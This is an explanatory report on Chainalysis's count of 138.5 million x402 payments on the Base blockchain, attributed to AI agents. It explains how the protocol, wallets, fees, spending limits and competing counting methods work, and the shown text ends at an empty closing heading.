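# The Chainalysis count of 138 million AI agent payments on the Base blockchain

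## What Chainalysis reported and the terms needed to read it

On 14 October 2026 Chainalysis, an American company that analyses blockchain transactions, published the report *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*. Agentic commerce is buying and paying by AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, and the agents in this report also pay for services as they work, without a person approving each payment. Chainalysis counted payments made through one protocol, x402, on one blockchain, Base. The running total had reached about 138.5 million by the end of the third quarter of 2026, according to *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026).

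The 138 million figure is a number of payments, not a sum of money. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported the findings in *Fortune* on the day of publication, with comments from Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis. The headline, "Total payments on Base blockchain eclipse 138 million", has no unit, so a reader used to financial news could easily assume dollars. The dollar total is much smaller. Researchers cited in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* counted 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth about $44.1 million in total, or 32 cents each on average. A settlement is the recorded transfer that completes a payment.

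The 138.5 million payments are a total for Base, wherever the payer is, despite "North America" in the title. *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology site FintecDaily, describes a breakdown by the paying wallet's country, in which Chainalysis attributed about 90% of code auditing activity to wallets from China.

Grigera Naón gives four main findings:

- The running total of x402 payments on Base stood at about 1,500 in mid-2025 and had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026.
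- More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.
- The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.
- Around 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, against roughly 71% a year earlier.

Chainalysis reads the last two as signs that developers now use agents for continuing work and have moved past one-off experiments.

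### An agent with $20 to spend

A developer might set an AI agent to write a weekly briefing on coffee prices and give it $20 to buy data. The agent is a program that sends the developer's instructions to an AI model. The model outputs a next step, such as searching for a supplier, requesting last week's prices or making a payment, and the program executes that step and returns the result to the model. The developer sets the task and the budget at the start and does not look at individual purchases.

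Suppose the supplier charges 2 cents for each price series. The $20 then covers 1,000 requests, and if the agent pays for each one through x402 on Base, the Chainalysis total rises by 1,000. If the supplier instead sold all the data as one file for $20, the total would rise by one.

The $20 sits in a wallet, which consists of a blockchain address and the key that controls its funds. The address works like an account number, so anyone can send money to it. Sending money out requires a digital signature that can only be made with the key, which the developer lets the agent's program use. An agent that buys the wrong data, or buys the same data forty times, can waste at most $20 unless the developer adds money to the wallet. Since a new wallet costs nothing to create, the developer could also spread the money over ten wallets with $2 in each. Ten wallets may therefore belong to ten developers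 or to one, so the number of wallets in a statistic doesn't show how many developers are behind them.

The wallet holds a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Bitcoin would be awkward for 2-cent prices because its value can move by several per cent in a day. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, a dollar stablecoin that the American company Circle issues and redeems. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) put USDC's share of AI agent payments at 98.8%. In the example, the developer buys 20 USDC, perhaps on an exchange, and sends them to the agent's address.

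A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions kept by many computers, which follow common rules for adding entries so that they agree on every balance without a bank. When the agent buys a price series, the ledger records that one address sent 0.02 USDC to another at a certain time. Anyone can read this entry, so Chainalysis could count payments on Base without asking buyers or sellers for their records. But the entry does not identify the people behind the two addresses, or prove that the data arrived or that an AI model was involved in the purchase.

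Base is a low-fee blockchain incubated by Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange. It processes transactions in batches and settles them to Ethereum, an older blockchain where space is scarcer and more expensive. Recording a transaction requires a fee, called gas, and batching spreads Ethereum's fees across many payments. FintecDaily reports that settling a USDC payment on Base costs less than one cent. US card processors often charge a fixed fee of around 30 cents per online payment. At that rate, the coffee data supplier would owe $300 in fees on $20 of sales, and would have to sell subscriptions or bundles instead of single price series.

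In May 2025, Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol (a set of rules by which programs exchange messages). It is named after status code 402, which the web's technical standards reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required" and which hardly anyone used. Under x402, a web server can respond to a request for data with a price, and the agent's program can pay and collect the data within the same web request, without first opening an account.

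### Why x402 alone, and what that leaves out

Grigera Naón reports that Chainalysis centred its research on x402 because the protocol's designers built it for agent-to-agent commerce. "Agent-to-service" would be a closer description of the coffee example, since the seller there is an ordinary company with a web server. It would also better fit the purchases she describes, such as live web data and tools that check code for security flaws.

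x402 is also a practical choice for an analyst who wants a large and complete public record. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, compared it with three other standards for agent payments and found that x402 had the widest adoption and was the only one whose payments an outsider could all see on a public ledger. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also calls it the most widely deployed protocol for purchases of this kind.

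The other three standards are AP2, ACP and MPP. Google's AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, can incorporate x402, so a purchase arranged under AP2 can be paid over x402 and included in the count. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that a user can complete a purchase within a conversation. MPP, the Machine Payments Protocol, comes from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo and serves machine-to-machine purchases much like those made over x402. The notes in Clifford Chance's *roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) place each of the four standards at a different layer of payment, so they compete only partly.

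Many purchases made with the help of AI cannot be counted this way. If a developer asks a chatbot to order a keyboard and pays the shop by card, the order leaves no x402 record on Base, even though an AI system handled much of the transaction. Visa is also developing card payments for agents that act more independently. According to the data company Dune, Visa contributed a card-based specification to MPP and released Visa CLI, a tool that lets agents make card payments from a command line. Dune described the tool as a beta version, with more than 20 European banks piloting it. Card networks keep their transaction records private, so an outside analyst could not add these payments to the count even if they became numerous.

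MPP also complicates counting because it has a feature called sessions, which lets an agent authorise a spending limit and then make many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each. According to Dune's documentation, the ledger records the money set aside and the settlement, while the use in between is metered elsewhere. The coffee agent's 1,000 requests could then leave a handful of entries under MPP but 1,000 under x402, which makes one transfer per request. Payment counts would therefore be a poor guide to which protocol carried more trade.

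The omission of MPP seems small so far. Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* reports about 115,000 MPP transactions, worth about $25,000, in the first few weeks after the protocol's launch in mid-March 2026. The same analysis covers 109.6 million x402 transactions since May 2025. However, the MPP sample is too early and too short to show how MPP and x402 compared by the autumn.

Counting only Base also leaves out x402 payments on other blockchains. TRM Labs found 198.9 million settlements across Base, Solana and Polygon, worth about $52.7 million in total, so the bitcoin news site TFTC is wrong to state that every x402 transaction settles on Base. Subtracting the Chainalysis figure from TRM's would not give a reliable number for Solana and Polygon, because the two companies counted separately and may differ in what they include. Still, the 138.5 million figure falls short of all x402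 payments, and further short of all payments by AI agents.

On the other hand, the count could overstate payments by AI agents, because any program can pay through x402, including a simple script with no AI model, and one operator can send payments between its own wallets. The trade publication PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto's Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) cautions that genuinely autonomous commerce is harder to establish than the headline counts suggest. Chainalysis counted x402 payments on Base, and calling them payments by AI agents is an interpretation.

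### What Chainalysis, Coinbase and Circle gain from growth

Chainalysis sells software for tracing funds on blockchains, monitoring transactions as they happen and judging the risk attached to a wallet, according to the product list in its *Crypto Sanctions* (2026). It markets these products to police forces, exchanges and financial institutions, which will have more activity to monitor and more reason to buy if agents come to pay on public ledgers rather than by card. Chainalysis made this connection in an earlier analysis of x402, which said that blockchain data help institutions assess risk and exposure, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. Jardine, who told *Fortune* that growth is "likely to be exponential", works for a company that would profit from that growth.

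Coinbase has several financial interests in x402. It introduced the protocol, and it operates Base, where most x402 activity takes place and each transaction brings in a fee. It also supplies wallets. Amazon's cloud division launched a payment service for agents in May 2026 that, according to FintecDaily, lets developers choose between a Coinbase wallet and a Stripe one. The fees bring in little for now. Each payment costs less than a cent to settle, so the total for all 138.5 million is under $1.4 million, a small sum for a company of Coinbase's size. Coinbase has more to gain if developers adopt its protocol and blockchain before they get used to another way of paying.

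Coinbase no longer develops x402 alone. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare joined to support development, and in July 2026 a foundation for the protocol launched under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Its 40 members include Google and Stripe, as well as Visa and Mastercard, whose card networks x402 might bypass. Visa is also contributing to MPP and building card tools for agents. Membership shows that these companies want a say in the protocol, but it is weak evidence that they expect it to prevail over competing protocols.

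Circle earns interest on the reserves that back USDC, so it gains when people and programs hold more of the token. It gains less when the same tokens merely change hands faster, and an agent that spends its $20 within the hour holds them only briefly. Even $44 million kept in USDC for a full year at 4% interest would yield only about $1.8 million. Like Coinbase, Circle stands to gain mainly from future volume. Circle can also freeze USDC, a risk that holders of cash don't face. The Chainalysis report includes a comment from Circle, relayed by FintecDaily, that stablecoins are becoming the infrastructure for settlement between machines, in amounts too small to be worthwhile for card networks.

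These interests give little reason to doubt the number, because anyone can repeat the count on Base's public ledger, and the 136.7 million settlements that EconoTimes reported differ from the Chainalysis total by little more than 1%. They are a stronger reason to be careful about how the number is described, especially the claim that AI agents made the payments, which counting transfers cannot confirm.

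## How an AI agent is funded and pays for a service

A standard x402 payment involves no credit, so the agent's wallet must hold money before the first purchase. The coffee developer bought USDC on an exchange to fund the wallet. Users of AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, can instead fund it with a credit card and must then give the agent permission to spend from it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*.

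The developer can also use the software that controls the wallet's key to set a spending limit tighter than the wallet's balance, such as 5 cents per purchase or $5 per day.

Base's *Pay for services with x402* describes agents that pay without human approval once they have a funded wallet. Other agents need a person to approve each payment. In May 2026, Coinbase launched Base MCP, a tool that connects AI assistants to a user's Base account, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026). Base's *x402 payments* explains that users of Base MCP must approve and sign every paid request. Both methods use x402, so some x402 payments on Base have had a person's approval.

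### A one-cent purchase, step by step

Suppose the coffee agent needs a frost forecast for farms in Brazil, and a weather service sells one for $0.01. The developer may have given the agent the service's web address, or the agent may find it in a directory such as Coinbase's Bazaar. AWS says agents on its platform can reach more than 10,000 paid web addresses through the Bazaar.

The agent's program starts the purchase by requesting the forecast over HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange web pages. Every HTTP response includes a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page that does not exist. Because the request came without a payment, the weather server responds with 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. Under *x402 Specification v2*, these include the price, the token, the blockchain, the seller's address and the number of seconds allowed for payment.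 The price of one cent appears as 10000 because the protocol counts in USDC's smallest unit, a millionth of a dollar. A seller can list several options, such as USDC on Base or USDC on Solana, and the agent's program picks one.

The program then decides whether to pay. It can pass the price to the AI model and act on the model's output, or it can automatically pay any price below a set limit. If payment is automatic, the model may have chosen the forecast but plays no part in deciding whether to pay for it.

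To pay, the program writes a short message and signs it with the wallet's key. The message has six fields:

- the payer's address
- the seller's address
- the amount
- the time from which the message is valid
- the time at which it expires
- a random number, called a nonce, which prevents anyone from using the message twice.

No money has moved yet. The signed message is like a cheque for 1 cent made out to the weather service, but in the specification's example it is valid for only 65 seconds.

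This kind of token transfer is an authorised transfer, defined by the technical standard EIP-3009. In an ordinary transfer on Base, the wallet's owner submits the transaction and pays the gas in ether, the currency of Ethereum. An agent would then need both ether and USDC to buy a 1-cent forecast. EIP-3009 lets the owner sign the transfer while someone else submits it and pays the gas, so the agent only needs USDC.

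The program then repeats its request for the forecast with the signed message attached. The weather server forwards the message and its own terms to a facilitator, a service that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain for sellers. The facilitator verifies that the signature is genuine, the wallet holds at least 1 cent, the amount covers the price and the message has not expired. It also compares the message with the server's terms and simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.

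The next steps depend on the seller's software. In Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the server prepares the forecast after these checks, then has the facilitator settle the payment. The facilitator submits the signed message to the USDC contract, the program on Base that tracks who owns which tokens. The contract moves 0.01 USDC directly from the agent's wallet to the seller's. The facilitator never holds the money and cannot raise the amount or change the recipient, because any change would invalidate the signature. Once the transfer succeeds, the server sends the forecast with a confirmation that includes the transaction's identifier on Base. The whole exchange takes a few seconds.

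| Party | What it has access to | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The budget and, afterwards, the wallet's payment history | Nothing for a single purchase, unless the wallet requires approval |
| Agent's program | The request, the price, the seller's address and the forecast | The authorised transfer |
| Weather server | The request and the payer's wallet address, but not necessarily a name | Nothing |
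| Facilitator | The seller's terms, the authorised transfer and often a description of the purchase | The blockchain transaction that carries the transfer |
| Anyone reading Base's ledger | Both wallet addresses, the amount, the time and the facilitator's address | Nothing |

The facilitator often has a better record of what agents buy than the public ledger does. Stantchev (2026) points out in *Hardening x402* that the web address and description of a purchase go to the server and the facilitator before any money moves, typically without a data processing agreement. This can compromise privacy because web addresses sometimes contain a customer's name or email address. The ledger contains no description of the purchase, so analysts have to recognise x402 payments by other signs, such as the blockchain addresses that facilitators use.

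Sellers don't have to use a facilitator. A weather service with its own connection to Base could check and submit payments itself, but Coinbase's *Facilitator* recommends using a facilitator to avoid that work. Coinbase's own facilitator also screens payments and declines those involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. Circle runs two facilitators. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts Coinbase's share of x402 transactions on all blockchains at 32.7% in mid-May 2026, and the combined share of the three largest facilitators at 71%.

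The forecast had a fixed price, so the payment used x402's "exact" scheme. Under the "upto" scheme, the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller collects only the actual cost. This suits purchases such as text from an AI model, when neither side knows in advance how long the text will be.

### From an unused status code to a foundation

*x402 protocol*, a guide for developers, dates status code 402 to HTTP version 1.1 in 1997. A server could send the code but had no standard way to state a price or where to send the money, so a browser could do little with it. Cloudflare (2025) attributes the code's limited use to this lack of a standard.

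Small payments were also too expensive. *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) mentions an earlier project at 21.co to make very small payments with Bitcoin. The project used payment channels, which let two parties exchange many payments and record only the start and end on the blockchain, but opening and closing a channel was expensive. According to the paper, fees on blockchains such as Base had dropped to 1 cent by 2025.

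Coinbase released x402 on 6 May 2025, with AWS, Anthropic and Circle among the launch partners. The developers revised the protocol after six months of use. According to x402's list of changes, version 2 made other blockchains easier to add and put all payment data in the headers of web requests and responses. Headers are the fields that carry technical information alongside a page's content.

Sources disagree on when the x402 Foundation began, because several announcements preceded its actual start:

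- **23 September 2025:** Cloudflare and Coinbase announced that they intended to create a foundation.
- **2 April 2026:** The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it was launching the x402 Foundation and that the protocol was moving there from Coinbase. It named 22 initial supporters.
- **14 July 2026:** The foundation became operational, and Coinbase completed the transfer of the protocol, according to a later release from the Linux Foundation (2026).

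July 2026 is the better date for the foundation's start, since the July release describes the April step as an "intent to launch". API Evangelist, a site about web interfaces, dates the project's technical charter earlier, to 31 March. Microsoft was among the 22 supporters in April but is not on the July list of members.

The x402 Foundation handles governance and funding, and anyone can contribute to the technical work, according to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*. Coinbase still runs the largest facilitator.

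The foundation also wants x402 to support ordinary payment methods, including cards. Version 2 already lets a seller specify a national currency instead of a token. But card payments made over x402 would not appear on Base's ledger.

A server that responds with status code 402 is not necessarily using x402. IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft from the organisation that develops internet standards, describes a different way to request and confirm payment with the same code.

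### Fees compared with card payments

The usual argument for x402 is that cards are too expensive for very small purchases. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, cite the standard US rate that the payment company Stripe charges for online card payments, which is 2.9% of the price plus 30 cents. For a purchase of 3 cents, the fee would be:

$0.03 × 2.9% + $0.30 = $0.30087

The seller would pay a fee of about 30 cents to collect 3 cents. The fee would exceed any price below about 31 cents, and most of the payments that Chainalysis counted were smaller than that.

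For Base, the gas cost can be estimated from actual payments. EconoTimes reports that facilitators paid $355,583 in gas for the 136,708,672 settlements in the study by Ling, Zhou and colleagues:

$355,583 ÷ 136,708,672 = $0.0026

The average settlement therefore used about a quarter of a cent in gas, less than a hundredth of the card fee on a 3-cent purchase. Gas is still a noticeable cost at the smallest prices, as the fees in relation to the price show:

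| Price of purchase | Card fee | Card fee as share of price | Average gas as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.3003 | about 3,000% | 26% |
| $0.03 | $0.3009 | about 1,000% | 9% |
| $20.00 | $0.88 | 4.4% | 0.01% |

Sellers usually pay less than the average gas cost. Coinbase charges them nothing for the first 1,000 transactions a month and a tenth of a cent for each additional one, which is about 3% of a 3-cent sale. If Coinbase's gas costs are near the average, it loses money on each of these payments. It may accept the loss to attract sellers, or its current gas costs may be lower than the average over the study's 280 days. The low fee also makes it cheap to inflate the number of payments.

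Comparing x402 with a single card payment overstates its advantage, however, because a seller of 3-cent data would be unlikely to charge a card for each request. It could add up a customer's requests and charge once a month, or sell credit in advance. Reppel and colleagues themselves mention prepaid access and subscriptions as existing ways for agents to pay. If the coffee developer bought $20 of credit from one data supplier by card, the fee would be 88 cents. The credit would cover 666 purchases at 3 cents each, so the fee would be about 0.13 cents per purchase, half the average gas cost on Base.

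x402 has a clearer advantage when an agent buys a little from many sellers. Suppose the coffee agent makes one 3-cent purchase from each of 50 suppliers. The purchases cost $1.50, and the gas at the average rate adds 13 cents. If every supplier required $20 of prepaid credit instead, the developer would have to open 50 accounts, put up $1,000 and cause $44 in card fees, and most of the credit might never be used. An x402 wallet also works like prepaid credit, but any seller that accepts x402 on Base can take payment from it.

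A card-based service could offer something similar by selling one balance that works with many suppliers and paying them once a month. Each supplier would have to join that service, just as each now has to adopt x402. So the saving from x402 depends less on the price of a single purchase than on how many suppliers an agent uses and how often it returns to each.

x402 has itself adopted batching. Coinbase's facilitator supports a "batch-settlement" scheme, in which it checks many signed payments without using the blockchain and later settles them together. One transaction on Base can then cover thousands of payments. This reduces fees but, like MPP's sessions, leaves fewer entries on the ledger than there were payments. Under the "exact" and "upto" schemes, each accepted payment still has its own transaction.

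### Spending limits

x402 has no rule for how much an agent may spend. The specification leaves budgets to the developers of wallets and agents. This matters because the seller sets the price, and an agent's program without a limit may sign whatever amount the server requests. If the weather service mistakenly asked for $15 instead of 1 cent, the coffee agent could pay it from its $20 balance.

Stantchev's solution is a program that checks each payment before the agent signs it. The developer can set limits per payment, per day and per seller, and the program blocks any payment that would exceed one. A limit of 5 cents per payment would stop the $15 purchase, while a daily limit would stop an agent that kept buying the same 1-cent forecast.

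Amazon offers such controls commercially through AgentCore payments, part of a set of tools for running AI agents. The service became generally available on 18 August 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). It works with both x402 and MPP. Each purchase takes place within a payment session. The developer sets an expiry time for the session and can also set a budget. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* has a budget of $100 and lasts 60 minutes.

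For the weekly coffee briefing, the developer might choose a $5 budget and the same 60-minute limit. The agent could buy up to 500 forecasts at 1 cent each. AgentCore checks the remaining budget before it signs a payment, so it would reject the payment for a 501st forecast and would immediately reject a $15 request. After an hour it would reject every request, even if most of the $5 remained. A payment that AgentCore fails to sign does not reduce the budget.

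According to AWS, these limits guard against an agent that misreads a response as permission to spend, or that repeats a request and pays twice. The budget check is ordinary software that runs outside the AI model, so it applies whatever the model outputs. The agent also cannot directly access the wallet's credentials. AgentCore uses short-lived access codes to have the wallet provider sign each payment.

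A session budget limits the possible loss, but the agent can still waste the money. The coffee agent could spend its entire $5 on forecasts for the wrong country. The budget also applies to only one session, so four sessions with $5 each could empty a $20 wallet. A developer can set a firm limit across all sessions by putting less money in the wallet.

### Paying without proof of delivery

Neither the entry on Base nor the weather server's confirmation proves that the server delivered the forecast. The confirmation contains the payer's address, the blockchain and the transaction's identifier, but no evidence about the forecast. If the server sent yesterday's forecast or an empty file, the entry on Base would look the same.

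Ling, Chen and colleagues note that the agent's signature covers the amount and the recipient but not the item, so it cannot show whether the agent paid for a frost forecast or a rainfall map. A developer can save the server's response and complain to the seller, but the specification only gives facilitators functions for checking and settling payments, not reversing them. A dispute over a 1-cent forecast would rarely be worth anyone's time, so the practical remedy is to stop buying from that seller. A buyer of a $50 report would have more reason to want a refund.

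Someone who exploits weaknesses in x402 software can obtain a service without paying, or cause a buyer to pay and receive nothing. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) demonstrated both outcomes in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*. They ran more than 25,000 payment requests in test environments, examined three open-source software packages and tested four live services. Ling, Chen and colleagues found further ways to obtain services without valid payment, both in Coinbase's official software and in a live service. Both teams reported their findings to the companies concerned.

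These studies show what is possible under test conditions, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. A payment count could not show this either, because it omits services obtained without payment and includes payments for which the buyer received nothing, counting them like any other payment.

Many of the problems arise because a web server can respond within milliseconds, while a blockchain transaction takes longer to become final. A seller that delivers as soon as the facilitator has checked the payment responds faster, but may never receive the money if settlement fails. Jin and colleagues found that developers fixed payment failures by withholding the service until settlement had succeeded. The sequence that Coinbase describes also withholds the service until then, but the server does the work first, so a failed payment can still waste the seller's effort. Little is wasted if the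 service is a stored weather forecast, but a seller that runs an expensive AI model for each request may prefer to settle the payment before starting work.

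## How payments by agents are identified and counted

Base's ledger does not label x402 payments. An x402 payment is defined by the web messages that the buyer's program and the seller's server exchange, but the blockchain records only the resulting transfer of USDC. Chainalysis and every other analyst therefore need a rule for picking out x402 payments from the other transfers on Base, and different rules give different totals.

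### What a payment leaves on the ledger

When the coffee agent buys its 1-cent forecast, the USDC contract writes two records. The transfer record shows that 0.01 USDC went from the agent's address to the weather service's. The other record, an event called AuthorizationUsed, contains the agent's address and the nonce from the signed message. The contract writes this event for every authorised transfer. As Ling, Zhou and colleagues point out, an x402 payment therefore looks the same as an authorised transfer unrelated to x402.

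The records also don't show who or what decided to pay. Suppose three developers buy the same forecast. One has an agent whose AI model picks the weather service and accepts the price. Another wrote a ten-line script that buys the forecast every morning. The third uses an AI assistant through Base MCP and approves the purchase by hand. All three payments leave the same records, apart from the addresses, nonces and times. Hodge (2026) notes in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, that scheduled jobs and load tests (many requests sent to a server to see how much traffic it can take) look just like an agent's purchases.

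The facilitator submits the transaction, so the ledger records the facilitator's address as the sender. Ling and colleagues therefore identified payers from the AuthorizationUsed event, which records the address that signed the authorization. They found 491,587 paying addresses on Base but only 129 facilitator addresses that submitted the payments, so counting senders would have greatly understated the number of payers.

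Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an investigation by a blockchain data company, describes another way to miscount payments. The USDC contract forwards each call to a second contract, so every payment appears twice in the data that Bitquery used. Bitquery removed the duplicates, which would have doubled its counts.

### Counting every authorised transfer

The simplest rule is to count every AuthorizationUsed event. Ling and colleagues found 140,274,969 of these events on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, for transfers worth $772.1 million. This count is an upper bound on x402 payments in USDC, because every such payment triggers the event, but so do many other transfers.

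The rule misses x402 payments in tokens that don't support authorised transfers. Dune's public dataset, documented in *Agentic Payments*, includes them by also tracking a separate authorisation method called Permit2. These payments involve little money, since Hodge found that USDC made up 99.6% of x402 value.

The upper bound is close to the number of payments but far above their total dollar value. When Ling and colleagues kept only the transfers submitted by known facilitators, 97.5% of the transfers remained but only 5.7% of the money. The 3.6 million transfers they removed averaged about $204 each.

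Many of the large transfers come from businesses that use the same method for other purposes. An authorised transfer lets someone else pay the gas, which is useful to shops, trading venues and bridges (services that move tokens from one blockchain to another) as well as to x402 sellers.

Bitquery counted 18.3 million authorised USDC transfers, worth a total of $2.59 billion, in August 2026 on the blockchains Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, Ethereum and Optimism. Arbitrum, another low-fee blockchain that settles to Ethereum, had less than 2% of the transfers but 90% of the money. A single contract received 97.5% of that money. The contract is part of a bridge that uses Circle's system for moving USDC between blockchains, and the median transfer into it was $749.

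Without the bridge contract, the total for all five blockchains falls from $2.59 billion to $317 million. Bitquery's title attributes the full $2.6 billion to x402, but its own findings contradict this, because people who send USDC across a bridge are not buying anything through x402.

Base has a smaller version of the same problem. Online shops there can take payments through a Coinbase checkout contract that also uses authorised transfers. In August the contract handled about 169,000 payments worth $7.0 million. They made up 1.7% of Base's authorised transfers by number but 19% by value.

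Bitquery tries to separate agents from other users by the size and destination of their payments. It assumes that agents pay fractions of a cent while people move dollars, and that payments in a market go to many sellers while payments to a bridge or exchange go to one address. The result depends heavily on the size limit. On Polygon, 5.7 million payments were for exactly 1 cent, so a limit just below 1 cent would have excluded all of them.

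A small payment is also weak evidence that an AI model made it. One wallet on Base sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, about three every second. Bitquery describes this wallet as an agent, but a simple script could pay just as steadily. The 1-cent payments on Polygon cycled among a few hundred paying addresses and a few dozen receiving ones. Those payments and the Base wallet's make up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. The rest come to about 2.2 million a month, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers on four blockchains.

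### Counting only transfers from known facilitators

Ling and colleagues use a narrower rule. Let *A* be all USDC transfers on Base that trigger an AuthorizationUsed event, and let *F* be all transfers that a known facilitator submitted. A transfer counts as an x402 payment only if it belongs to both sets:

x402 payments = *A* ∩ *F*

This rule gives 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million.

Selecting transfers by submitting address alone would include unrelated ones, because addresses that submit authorised transfers often do other business. Ling and colleagues found 5,587 addresses that had submitted at least one authorised transfer, whether or not they were known x402 facilitators. All the USDC transfers these addresses sent total $42.3 billion, about 960 times the total under the narrower rule. Much of this came from companies moving money between their own accounts, or from trading on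 blockchain-based financial services.

Anyone can become a facilitator, so there is no official register of them. Ling and colleagues combined two lists, one from the data company Allium and one from x402scan, a public index of x402 activity. The combined list has 30 facilitators, which use the 129 addresses mentioned above. Hodge also counted payments that went through known facilitators. Dune identifies payments using both the facilitator's address and the form of the transfer, and adds new facilitators as they appear.

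Dune's dataset has separate rows for payments and protocol fees, so counting every row could overstate the number of payments. Dune also classifies all these payments as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. But a facilitator's address only shows how a payment reached the blockchain. If the coffee developer used x402 to pay another of their own wallets, Dune would classify that payment the same way.

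A facilitator list can easily be incomplete. A seller may submit its own payments, as the weather service could, and a facilitator can start using new addresses at any time. Bitquery found that 20 wallets submitted nine out of ten authorised transfers on Base. One wallet funded all 20 in nearly identical instalments, so they probably have a single operator, but Bitquery could not identify that operator. A list without these wallets would have missed about 8.7 million transfers in August alone. The one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator settled nothing on Base in the 58 days that Bitquery's records covered.

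The list can also cause overcounting. If a known facilitator submitted an authorised transfer for a customer who never used x402, the rule would still count it.

Counting is harder on Solana, which has no equivalent of the AuthorizationUsed event. Ling and colleagues counted every USDC transfer on Solana for which a known facilitator paid the fee. They found 49.5 million, or about 177,000 a day, and treat this as an upper bound. Bitquery had no facilitator list for Solana, so it counted payments of 1 cent or less for which someone other than the payer covered the fee. It found 869,392 on one day in August. This daily figure may be higher because activity grew after June, but Bitquery's method also counts spam and other tiny transfers.

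### Matching payments to registered agents

Counting would be easier if every agent had a publicly registered wallet. ERC-8004, a technical standard in use since January 2026, provides blockchain registers where an agent's owner can list the agent and name a wallet that receives its payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the registers on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026 and matched x402 payments to the agents in them.

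The matching has to allow for agents that share a wallet and for owners who change wallets. A blockchain adds transactions in batches called blocks, so the block number shows when a payment took place. For each wallet *w* and block *b*, Xiong and colleagues define own(*w*, *b*) as the set of agents that named *w* as their payment wallet at that time. Suppose payment *p* arrived at wallet *w(p)* in block *b(p)*. They credit it to agent *a* only if:

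own(*w(p)*, *b(p)*) = {*a*}

Agent *a* must have been the only agent using that wallet when the payment arrived. If the weather service sold its forecasts through one registered agent with its own wallet, the coffee agent's 1 cent would count as the forecast agent's income. If the service also ran a rainfall agent from the same wallet, Xiong and colleagues would discard the payment because they couldn't tell which agent had earned it.

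The rule gives a minimum for what each agent received, because it leaves out payments to shared wallets and payments through escrow. In escrow, a shared contract holds the money and later releases it to an address other than the agent's registered wallet.

The bigger limitation for the Chainalysis figure is that this rule identifies only the agent that receives a payment, so the buyer could still be a script or a person. Registration is also not good evidence that an agent is in use. Of the 50,985 agents registered on Base, only about 15% had a valid registration file with at least one service address.

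### Comparing the published totals

Besides Chainalysis, Ling and colleagues, and TRM Labs, at least two other organisations have published totals. Visa and the data company Artemis removed from their total any payments they identified as tests or wash activity (transfers that only imitate trade). The crypto trading firm Keyrock reported 176 million payments worth $73 million, according to *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards.

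The averages in this table are the dollar totals divided by the number of payments.

| Source | Networks | Period | What it counts | Payments | Dollars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, reported by Ishtiaque | Base | To the end of September 2026 | x402 payments | 138.5 million | No figure | – |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Authorised USDC transfers from known facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
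| TRM Labs, reported by Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon | From May 2025, published September 2026 | Payments through known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Keyrock, reported by OECD | Not specified | Published May 2026 | Payments by AI agents | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | x402 payments without identified wash and test activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

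Visa's count of 109.6 million is lower than the other totals partly because of these removals, and its data also end earliest. Visa describes the average x402 payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents. The description might fit the median, which a few large payments barely affect.

Keyrock's total has the highest dollar value, although TRM Labs counted more payments. Keyrock may have covered other networks or protocols, or used a rule that included more large transfers. The OECD entry doesn't list the networks or the rule, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right. A few large transfers would be enough to explain the difference. Ling and colleagues found that, on Base, transfers above $1,000 made up only 0.04% of authorised transfers but 89% of their total value.

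The totals from TRM Labs and Ling and colleagues are also hard to reconcile, even though both rely on facilitator lists. Ling and colleagues found $9.0 million in payments on Solana. Adding this to their Base total gives 186.2 million payments worth $53.2 million. TRM Labs also included Polygon and started four months earlier, yet its total is about half a million dollars lower. Its facilitator list may have been shorter, or its data may have ended earlier; Hodge gives no end date.

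### The puzzle in the Chainalysis total

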